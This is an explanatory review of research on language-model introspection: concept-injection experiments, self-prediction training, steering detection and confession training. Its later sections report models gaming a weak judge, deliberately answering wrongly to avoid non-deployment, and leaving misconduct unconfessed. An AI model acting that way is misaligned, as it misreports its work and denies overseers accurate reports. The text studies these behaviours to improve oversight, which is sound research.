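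Consistency is still a useful guide, because a capable model's consistent answers are usually right. It fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, and these are the errors a user is least likely to catch by asking again. Training on a wide range of subjects might help with familiar questions, but these results give little reason to expect it to reveal such errors on new ones. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their answers more than their accuracy.

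Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to knowing someone else from their record, and tracking consistency to knowing oneself from the inside. The first comparison fits another result from Xiao and colleagues. They trained one small model on the records of eight models to predict which answers each would get right. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of a predictor trained only on the record of the model in question. Much of what a predictor learns from one model's record therefore applies to other models too.

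The second comparison is less secure, because consistency also depends on the question. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of models' repeated answers to competition mathematics problems. This entropy correlated at about 0.5 with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. Among problems the model itself had solved, the correlation was still 0.40 on one benchmark and 0.48 on the other. A probe could therefore learn to predict consistency partly by recognising hard questions. A better test of self-knowledge would use questions on which one model is consistent and another is not, and check whether each model's activations predict its own consistency better than the other model's activations do.

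## Asking a model whether its activations have been altered

To rule out clues in the text, researchers can change only a model's activations and then ask the model whether anything has changed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first did this in late 2025 with a form of steering he calls concept injection.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, begins by finding a direction for a word such as "bread". He asks the model to tell him about bread, records its activations at one layer just before it replies, and subtracts its average activations for other words. He then tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On control trials he leaves the activations alone. On injection trials he changes them at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply:

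new activations = old activations + strength × concept direction.

Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

- Accuracy: the report must be true.
- Grounding: the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but may only be repeating its training.
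- Internality: this dependence must run through the model's activations and not through its own earlier text. A model that has written three sentences about bread could work out from them that something is wrong.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register that it is in the state, and not just express it. Injecting "love" may make a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", but this shows only a push towards the word.

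Grounding is one half of causal coupling. The other half is that the report, or the signal behind it, guides what the model does next, and none of the criteria requires this.

The yes-or-no question is meant to test the last criterion, because an injection that makes the model more likely to say "bread" does not in itself make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. He regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found a metacognitive representation inside the model.

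Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They made no false alarms in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. Other Claude models did worse.

In most failures, the model simply denied that a thought had been injected. In some replies, it denied the injection while showing its influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, Opus 4.1 reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections made the model lose track of what it was saying or write nonsense.

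The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident, but if he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the earlier activations. People in the card-trick experiments mostly missed the swap, whereas Opus could notice it when nothing had been injected.

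### Detecting a change and naming it

A model can name an injected concept without detecting the injection, because adding the direction for bread to its activations makes it more likely to write "bread" either way. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore scored detection and naming separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, injecting each concept at many layers.

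| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates are somewhat inflated because they exclude incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause, and for Llama they include only strengths at which detection peaked at 25 per cent or more. There were also few control trials, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent.

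Qwen answered "apple" on 3,542 of the 4,733 trials where it named the wrong concept. Its other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whichever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had detected some of the concept's meaning, their wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "ocean" for "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is, so they make up an answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of human introspection.

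Lindsey's own results also support this. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected the subtraction of a concept direction about as well as its addition, but the words it named after a subtraction followed no pattern.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change naming without changing detection. When the concept was bread, for example, they replaced the model's "Ok." reply to the instructions with "Bread." before asking the question. This hint caused no false alarms on control trials. On injection trials, it raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent at the layer where it helped most. The largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. The hint gave away the answer, so it was bound to improve naming. Detection also rose, so the two were only partly separated.

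When the injection stopped at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept correctly far less often, but its detection of the injection did not depend on continued steering in the same way. Correct names also came later in its replies than wrong ones, possibly because the continuing injection took time to override "apple".

### From an injection to a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that detect changes to its activations. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a model's layers and split each layer's computation into features that are easier to interpret.

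The researchers found a set of features, which they call gates, that push Gemma towards answering "no". The main gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether they add or subtract the concept direction. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond to some kinds of injection and make the gates less active. When the researchers removed this influence, the main gate became about twice as active.

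Gemma answers "no" by default, and an injection has to switch that answer off. To test this, Macar and colleagues reset up to 200 gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, and Gemma then falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them.

Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the model, in later layers. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2 per cent.

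The gates seem to develop late in training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without one. Macar and colleagues also tested public versions of another model, OLMo, from successive stages of its training. OLMo did not report injections more often on trials with one than on trials without one until it had been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training it to imitate good answers was not enough. It is a little surprising that the pairs did not have to be about introspection. Training on any one of the subjects they covered helped to some extent.

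Free-form replies need another language model to grade them, which can introduce errors. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this with a fixed set of answers. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one word or at none, and asked for the label of the altered word or "none". They recorded only which answer had the highest probability before the model wrote anything. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

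| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None" without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing at random would give the right position 10 per cent of the time. But Llama's answers depended heavily on the labels. Without an injection, it correctly answered "none" on 97 per cent of trials with letters in order, and on 13 per cent with digits in random order. Zou and colleagues had also chosen the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier tests, so accuracy on ordinary concepts would be lower.

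The researchers then studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. They call the first group gate heads and the second router heads.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues took a trial without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a trial with an injection at one word. They replaced the router heads' outputs with those from a trial with an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word on 3 to 5 per cent. In a separate test, resetting the gate heads to their normal outputs made the models answer "none" much more often, even when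 the router heads still carried the location of the injection. A model's activations can therefore contain the location of a change even when the model reports no change.

The two studies reached different conclusions about which components matter. Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole layers of attention heads hardly affected detection, which they traced to other components. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection continues up to the point where the model answers, whereas in Zou's, attention heads have to carry the information to that point from an earlier word.

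### Denying a change that the activations register

Some models' outputs deny an injection that their middle layers have registered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found this in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model built mainly for programming. They injected one of nine concepts while the model processed the opening of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The conversation was fixed in advance, so nothing the model had written could reveal the injection, and any trace had to come from the stored activations of the earlier text.

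The model almost always denied the injection when asked directly. The researchers then added a document to the instructions. The document explained how earlier activations can affect later ones in such models, said that introspection was possible, and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper.

| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with no injection | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| "Yes" after an injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |
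| d' | 0.13 | 2.15 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that the document did more than lower the model's threshold for saying yes. If only the threshold had changed, d' would have stayed at 0.13, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent would have come with a detection rate of about 1.1 per cent. Rates this small make d' imprecise, but even allowing for rounding, the 0.13 could be no higher than about 0.27.

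Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where the information was. This technique applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48 of 64. They were strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent after an injection, and then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. On trials where those models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials.

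These denials resemble GY's. In Qwen, the failure seems to occur between the signal and the report. But the logit lens only reads activations, and no one has yet shown by intervening in Qwen's last layers that those layers suppress the answer.

The document's effect is also hard to interpret. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of instructions and documents, scoring each by the average of its accuracy with and without an injection. The best combination, which scored 84 per cent, paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient with meaningless filler text. Telling the model, wrongly, that they had retrained it worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered the score from 75 to 38 per cent. So the document doesn't seem to work by teaching models facts about themselves that they can then use.

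The researchers acknowledge another weakness of the vague question. A model could answer it from the effect of the concept itself. For example, if the concept of cats is active, the model can say that something is salient without detecting any interference.

They also tested whether the model's activations showed which of nine concepts they had injected. The model had to pick a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write "death" or "truth" would not have raised the score. They measured success in bits, where 0 means guessing and 3.17 means a perfect match. The score was 0.61 without the document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 with the best combination of prompts. With those prompts, the activations indicated "programming" almost every time it was injected, but never "cats" or "bread".

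This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models can't tell what has changed. They reply that the injected concept may persist in the activations and match an item on the list, without the model recognizing that someone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

### Learned denials

Models may deny injections partly because developers have trained them to deny having inner states. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. False alarms also rose, from 0 to 7.3 per cent, so the model became more likely to say yes in general as well as better at reporting real injections.

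Macar and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers in which the preferred one affirmed having thoughts and internal states, and detection again rose substantially. Finally, they trained a single set of numbers to add to Gemma's activations on every trial. On concepts left out of this training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They think this addition mostly makes Gemma report more assertively rather than giving it a new ability, because the same layers remained the most sensitive.

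Lindsey tested versions of Claude trained not to refuse requests. Some reported injections better than the ordinary versions, but others often claimed injections on control trials, where there were none. A tendency to deny injections can hide real detection, but it also suppresses false reports, so removing it can increase both accurate and false reports.

Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, made models deny that they have emotions and then injected emotions into them. He gave two open models, Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2.6, a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion. He also fine-tuned Qwen on 1,200 answers it had written with the argument in its prompt. For comparison, he fine-tuned another copy of Qwen in the same way with an argument that it could not count letters.

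Kalfus injected an emotion while the model processed a fixed answer to a question such as how a doorknob latch works, and asked the model about its feelings only afterwards. This keeps the injection from directly pushing the later answer towards emotional words. He induced the model's denial himself, so he knows that it came from the argument or the training and not from introspection. He says only that the results may show internal effects of emotional introspection.

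### A push towards "yes"

An injection could also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and measured how far an injection shifted it from "no" towards "yes". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its apparent accuracy reached 97.3 per cent. But the same injections also shifted it towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and this general shift explained all of the apparent accuracy.

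The strongest early injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model started with log-odds of −3.96, so even the largest shift left "no" more likely than "yes".

Results differ in larger models. Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. In Qwen2.5-Coder, injections barely changed answers to clear factual questions. They did change answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under some instructions they changed these more than answers about the injection itself.

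Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls that copied the experiment's wording. At many layers, Qwen3 235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, on 29 per cent of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and on 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" explains much, but not all, of its answers at that setting.

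Macar and colleagues give another argument against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". If one direction in Gemma's activations meant "yes", adding it might trigger a report but subtracting it should not. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and calculated the difference between the two directions, then tried both adding and subtracting it. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

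Asking where an injection happened avoids the bias, because every possible answer is a location. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. This small model's yes-or-no answers had carried no information, but it picked the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. It could do both tasks only when the injection was in the early layers.

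As in GY's tests, the yes-or-no question requires a cut-off, unlike the choice between sentences. This may explain another apparent conflict. Macar and colleagues found no detection in models without assistant training, but *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 32B could locate an injection among nine sentences 89.6 per cent of the time without such training. Assistant training may therefore mainly help a model use information it already has to decide between yes and no.

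Locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge, however. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe on OLMo's activations just before it answered. Very early in OLMo's training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model itself did no better than chance (11.1 per cent). Even before training, when OLMo's weights were random, the same kind of probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled its training labels.

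The way these networks pass information along is thus enough to leave a trace of the injection at the point where the model answers. The model still has to learn to report that trace, but it can do so without being able to inspect anything harder to find, such as its reasons for an answer. The trained model's accuracy also depended on the location of the injection, falling from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when the injection moved from the first layer to the seventh.

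### Odd prompts and odd activations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that the answer can't be inferred from the text alone. It must also perform second-order computation, meaning that it represents something about its own representations, such as the fact that someone has tampered with them.

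Several earlier experiments fail the test of privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched its performance with a simple classifier that used only the model's starting representations of the words, before any layer had combined them. When they used arbitrary groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

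In another experiment, models judged how strongly they held conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. A classifier that saw only the starting representations of "Paris" and "Rome" again did about as well as the models, or better. The models may have been judging how common the names were.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet the second. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would be right about injections without representing anything about itself. Also, in Lindsey's experiment the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a general detector of unusual states would give the same answers as a detector of tampering.

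To distinguish between these, Singh and colleagues added trials on which they changed only the prompt. They told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they injected nothing. When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary control trials but often did after the obsession prompt.

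That result alone is weak evidence against introspection, because the prompt does change the model's activations and the model had no option to attribute the change to the text. The researchers therefore added this as a third option. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

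Lindsey had run a related test on Claude models. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the thought or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so an injection does not just make them hallucinate extra text. But copying a sentence is much easier than saying where an odd state came from. Singh and colleagues could not run their own test on Claude because its weights are not public.

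Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report depends on the internal change and the model does not simply translate that change into an answer. This part of the dispute is about the definition of introspection. A smoke alarm gives accurate, grounded reports about the air in a house, but Singh and colleagues would say that it does not understand what smoke is. Singh and colleagues also concede that a real self-monitor might represent its own state without knowing where the state came from, so failing their test does not rule out introspection.

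The size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether a model treats it as unusual. Opus 4.1 detected random directions only when they were much larger than concept directions, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. In the ten-word task, the models' accuracy was below chance when random directions were the same size as the concept directions. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts that they located badly. The well-located concepts produced changes at the gate heads that were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the heads were 1.20 to 1.80 times as responsive to them. The alarm therefore responds much more to some kinds of change than to others, which helps to explain why models miss so many injections.

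### After a year of experiments

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this work and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined the relation between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny mental states as part of their AI identity, and tested how much the rival explanations could account for.

He calls the results "fairly messy". In his view, other factors can produce much of what looks like access to internal states, which generally weakens the case for introspection. He doesn't think the question is settled. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to a few leading companies, and outsiders can't examine those models' activations.

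This makes Lindsey's results for Opus 4 and 4.1 hard to judge. The two models raised no false alarms and answered unrelated questions steadily, which is better evidence than most open models have provided, but the results from open models show how many other explanations need checking. Shiller argues that because similar behaviour in open models has simpler explanations, researchers with access to closed models must now show that theirs are different. Anthropic could start with the test that the open models failed, and ask Claude to distinguish an injected concept from one that the prompt told it to be obsessed with.

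## Training models to describe themselves and report their own misconduct

Without training for it, models detect changes to their activations only some of the time, and often can't identify what has changed. Developers could train them to do better by rewarding accurate reports. Whether this creates causal coupling depends on how a model earns the reward.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for predicting whether its reply to a question will be long or short. The model could base its prediction on the internal state that would produce the reply. It could also infer the length from the question, since explaining the French Revolution takes more words than naming the capital of Peru. Or it could rely on a memorised fact about itself, such as that it usually writes long replies. Only the first method makes the report depend on the state it describes.

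Two tests help separate these methods. One is to train a second model on the same examples and see whether it predicts the first model equally well. The other is to change the first model's behaviour after training it to make predictions, without giving it any new examples of predictions.

| How the model earns the reward | Does a second model do as well? | Do predictions follow a later change in behaviour? |
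|---|---|---|
| From its internal state | No | Yes |
| From clues in the question | Yes | Only if the clues still fit |
| From memorised facts about itself | Yes, if it learns the same facts | No |

### Predicting one's own replies

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own replies to a prompt, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then gave the model the prompt separately and compared the prediction with the actual reply. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning. Each model was trained on 30,000 examples, and the tests used new sets of prompts but the same kinds of question.

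GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained other models on the same kind of data to predict it.

| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the gap can't come from one being more capable. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. An older model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

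The predictions also contained information missing from the training examples, which gave only the most likely reply. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A well-calibrated model should predict "a" as the second letter of its reply 70 per cent of the time. On animal questions, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its behaviour fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training another model to predict Llama lowered the gap only to 21.3.

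For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how GPT-4o replied to other prompts. On prompts where its reply had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new reply 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. Its predictions had therefore changed along with its behaviour, though most were still wrong.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their reply internally and then work out the property they were asked about. This would explain why they failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the name of a story's main character, which a model can't work out in a single step. It would also mean that the models don't need a separate signal for self-monitoring, because they would be doing the task and reporting on the result. The reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's study did much the same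 when they solved problems while predicting whether they could.

Simulating itself would help a model predict its own behavior better than other models could, because no other model has the same weights. A nearly identical model might predict it almost as well, like the twin models in Song and colleagues' grammar experiments, but Binder and colleagues compared only models that differed a lot.

The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more to overseers. Models often abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted whether it would do so with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. The training also did not consistently improve Llama's results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

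### When training changes the behaviour and the report together

Fine-tuning a model to behave differently can also teach it to describe the new behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 8B, to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. They then asked it what its first or second word would be. Its accuracy improved, although it had never been trained on questions about itself. The researchers think it had learned to associate each prompt with its words, and gave the same word when a question mentioned that prompt.

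This weakens the second test. If GPT-4o learned new replies and new predictions from the same examples, its predictions could change to match its behaviour without depending on it.

Naphade and colleagues also found that untrained models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models did (p = 0.021). In one task, models had to predict, without reasoning in writing, what they would choose in an ethical dilemma if they did reason. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The researchers suggest that asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, so the result may not show knowledge of a future decision. Qwen3 32B did spread its attention more evenly over the text when asked for a prediction.

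Plunkett and colleagues wanted models to report why they make a choice as well as what they will choose. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each customer gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The customer chose the option with the higher value of

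score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where each w is a weight and each a is the option's score on that attribute. The models saw 50 choices for each customer but never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense couldn't reveal them: Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers used each model's choices on new options to estimate how heavily it actually weighted each attribute. They then asked the model to report these weights in separate conversations. After that, they trained it to report the correct weights for half of the customers and tested it on the other half. The table gives the correlations between reported and actual weights. The last row is for 100 new customers about whom the models had learned nothing, so the models' choices reflected preferences they already had.

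| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New customers, before and after training in reporting | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. They don't claim the models were introspecting, because learning the choices may also have given the models a tendency to describe them correctly, as in the experiment with random words.

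The weights GPT-4o actually used in its choices correlated at 0.84 with the weights researchers had tried to teach it. A stronger test would examine its reports in cases where the two differed. If the reports matched the weights it actually used, they would be more likely to depend on the process behind its choices.

The improvement for new customers is more promising, because the training hadn't created those preferences. But common sense could guide both the choice and the report, for example when a model chooses a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean. Training may also have taught the models to use the scale better. Comparing them with another model trained on the same reports would show how much of the improvement came from self-knowledge.

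*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes another approach, which starts by training many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. A single adapter, a small set of extra weights, then learns to make each copy describe its own behaviour. The test uses copies left out of this training, so the adapter can't pass by memorising a description of each one.

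### Training models to notice steering

Steering avoids the problem of learning the behaviour and its description together, because researchers can alter a model's activations after training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) trained seven open models to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts, along with examples that had no injection, a random injection, or a prompt suggesting the wrong concept, and tested them on 121 new concepts.

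Before training, the models detected at most 8 per cent of injections. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent and named the concept in 71.2 per cent. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 per cent. In the main tests, no model reported an injection when there was none. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so it did not keep pushing the model towards the concept while the model wrote its answer.

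These reports depend on the altered activations, but the trained Gemma 2 9B had learned to recognise a family of steering directions rather than interference in general. The researchers calculated directions in ten other ways and injected them at the same strength. The model detected 64 to 96 per cent of the injections whose directions were close to those used in training, but at most 9 per cent of the others.

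To find out how Gemma detected injections, the researchers traced an injection's effect through the model's later layers. Different concepts started as different directions but gradually turned towards a shared one. When the researchers added the expected end result to the final layer, the probability that Gemma reported an injection was 0.503, almost the same as after a normal injection (0.502). Adding the original concept direction there gave only 0.326. The untrained model transformed injections in a similar way, so training seems to have connected an existing process to the report.

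Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether training in detection helped models resist steering. They steered five models towards a wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions and counted how often each model gave it.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
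| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering worked better on every model after training, partly because strong steering often made the untrained models write nonsense, which did not count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, this happened in 55 per cent of the untrained Qwen 32B's replies. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

The training also did a lot of other damage. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, and even without steering, Qwen 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent. Because of this damage, the results can't show that detecting steering makes a model easier to steer, but they do show that a model can learn to report an intervention without learning to resist it. The researchers suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the process that produces the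 answer, and that models would need separate training to resist steering.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, tested whether such training has other benefits. They taught one copy of Gemma 3 27B only to detect injections, and another to name the concept as well. Both detected every injection of a new concept and raised no false alarms. But the copy trained only on detection named 2.6 per cent of the concepts correctly, while the other named 84.6 per cent. Detection and naming were separable in training, as they had been in untrained models.

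Both kinds of training taught the models to report that a concept had been injected, but neither helped much with anything else. In one test, the models had to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept, or while not thinking about it. The researchers measured how much this changed the models' activations in the direction of the concept, and found no significant improvement. In another test, with six concepts, the researchers asked the models whether the injected concept was living, without telling them what it was. Both trained copies answered "living" for concrete and spears.

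### A separate reward for confessing

Overseers most need a model to report its misconduct, but the model may have an incentive to hide it. If developers penalise a model whenever it admits to cheating, it will learn to cheat less, admit less, or both.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the second incentive. After the model answers, it receives another message requesting a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. One reward depends on the answer, and a separate reward depends only on the honesty of the report. If a model cheats and reports it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also receives the reward for honesty.

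The judge that scores the reports can be wrong about what happened, so a model might learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honest reports will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A false denial may also fool the judge half of the time, but the model can make a true confession convincing by pointing to the code that cheats. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half of the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

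The argument depends on how often denials succeed. If a model hides its cheating so well that the judge accepts 95 per cent of denials, a confession has to convince the judge even more often to be worthwhile. The incentive to confess is therefore weakest for the misconduct that overseers are least likely to find on their own.

In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge, which was bad at counting, became worse at spotting the model's failures. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that separate rewards can keep a report honest while the answers get worse, at least when the judge can easily check a confession.

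### How much misconduct goes unreported

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke it to cheat, invent facts, disobey or scheme. These tasks differed from those in training. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases.

This figure seems to be a share of all runs, not of the runs with misconduct. The share of misconduct that goes unreported would be more useful to an overseer, and it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of all runs, it would have hidden or missed about 9 per cent of its misconduct, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, 44 per cent.

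A follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to report that it had broken an instruction when it had behaved badly, and less likely to report only that it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

This could mean that the model became more honest, or that it checked its answers more thoroughly. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If the model seldom tried to hide its misconduct, these tests can't show whether the training would work on one that tries to.

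Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to answer questions wrongly because the instructions warned that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the cases that the confessions missed, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer would most want to know that motive.

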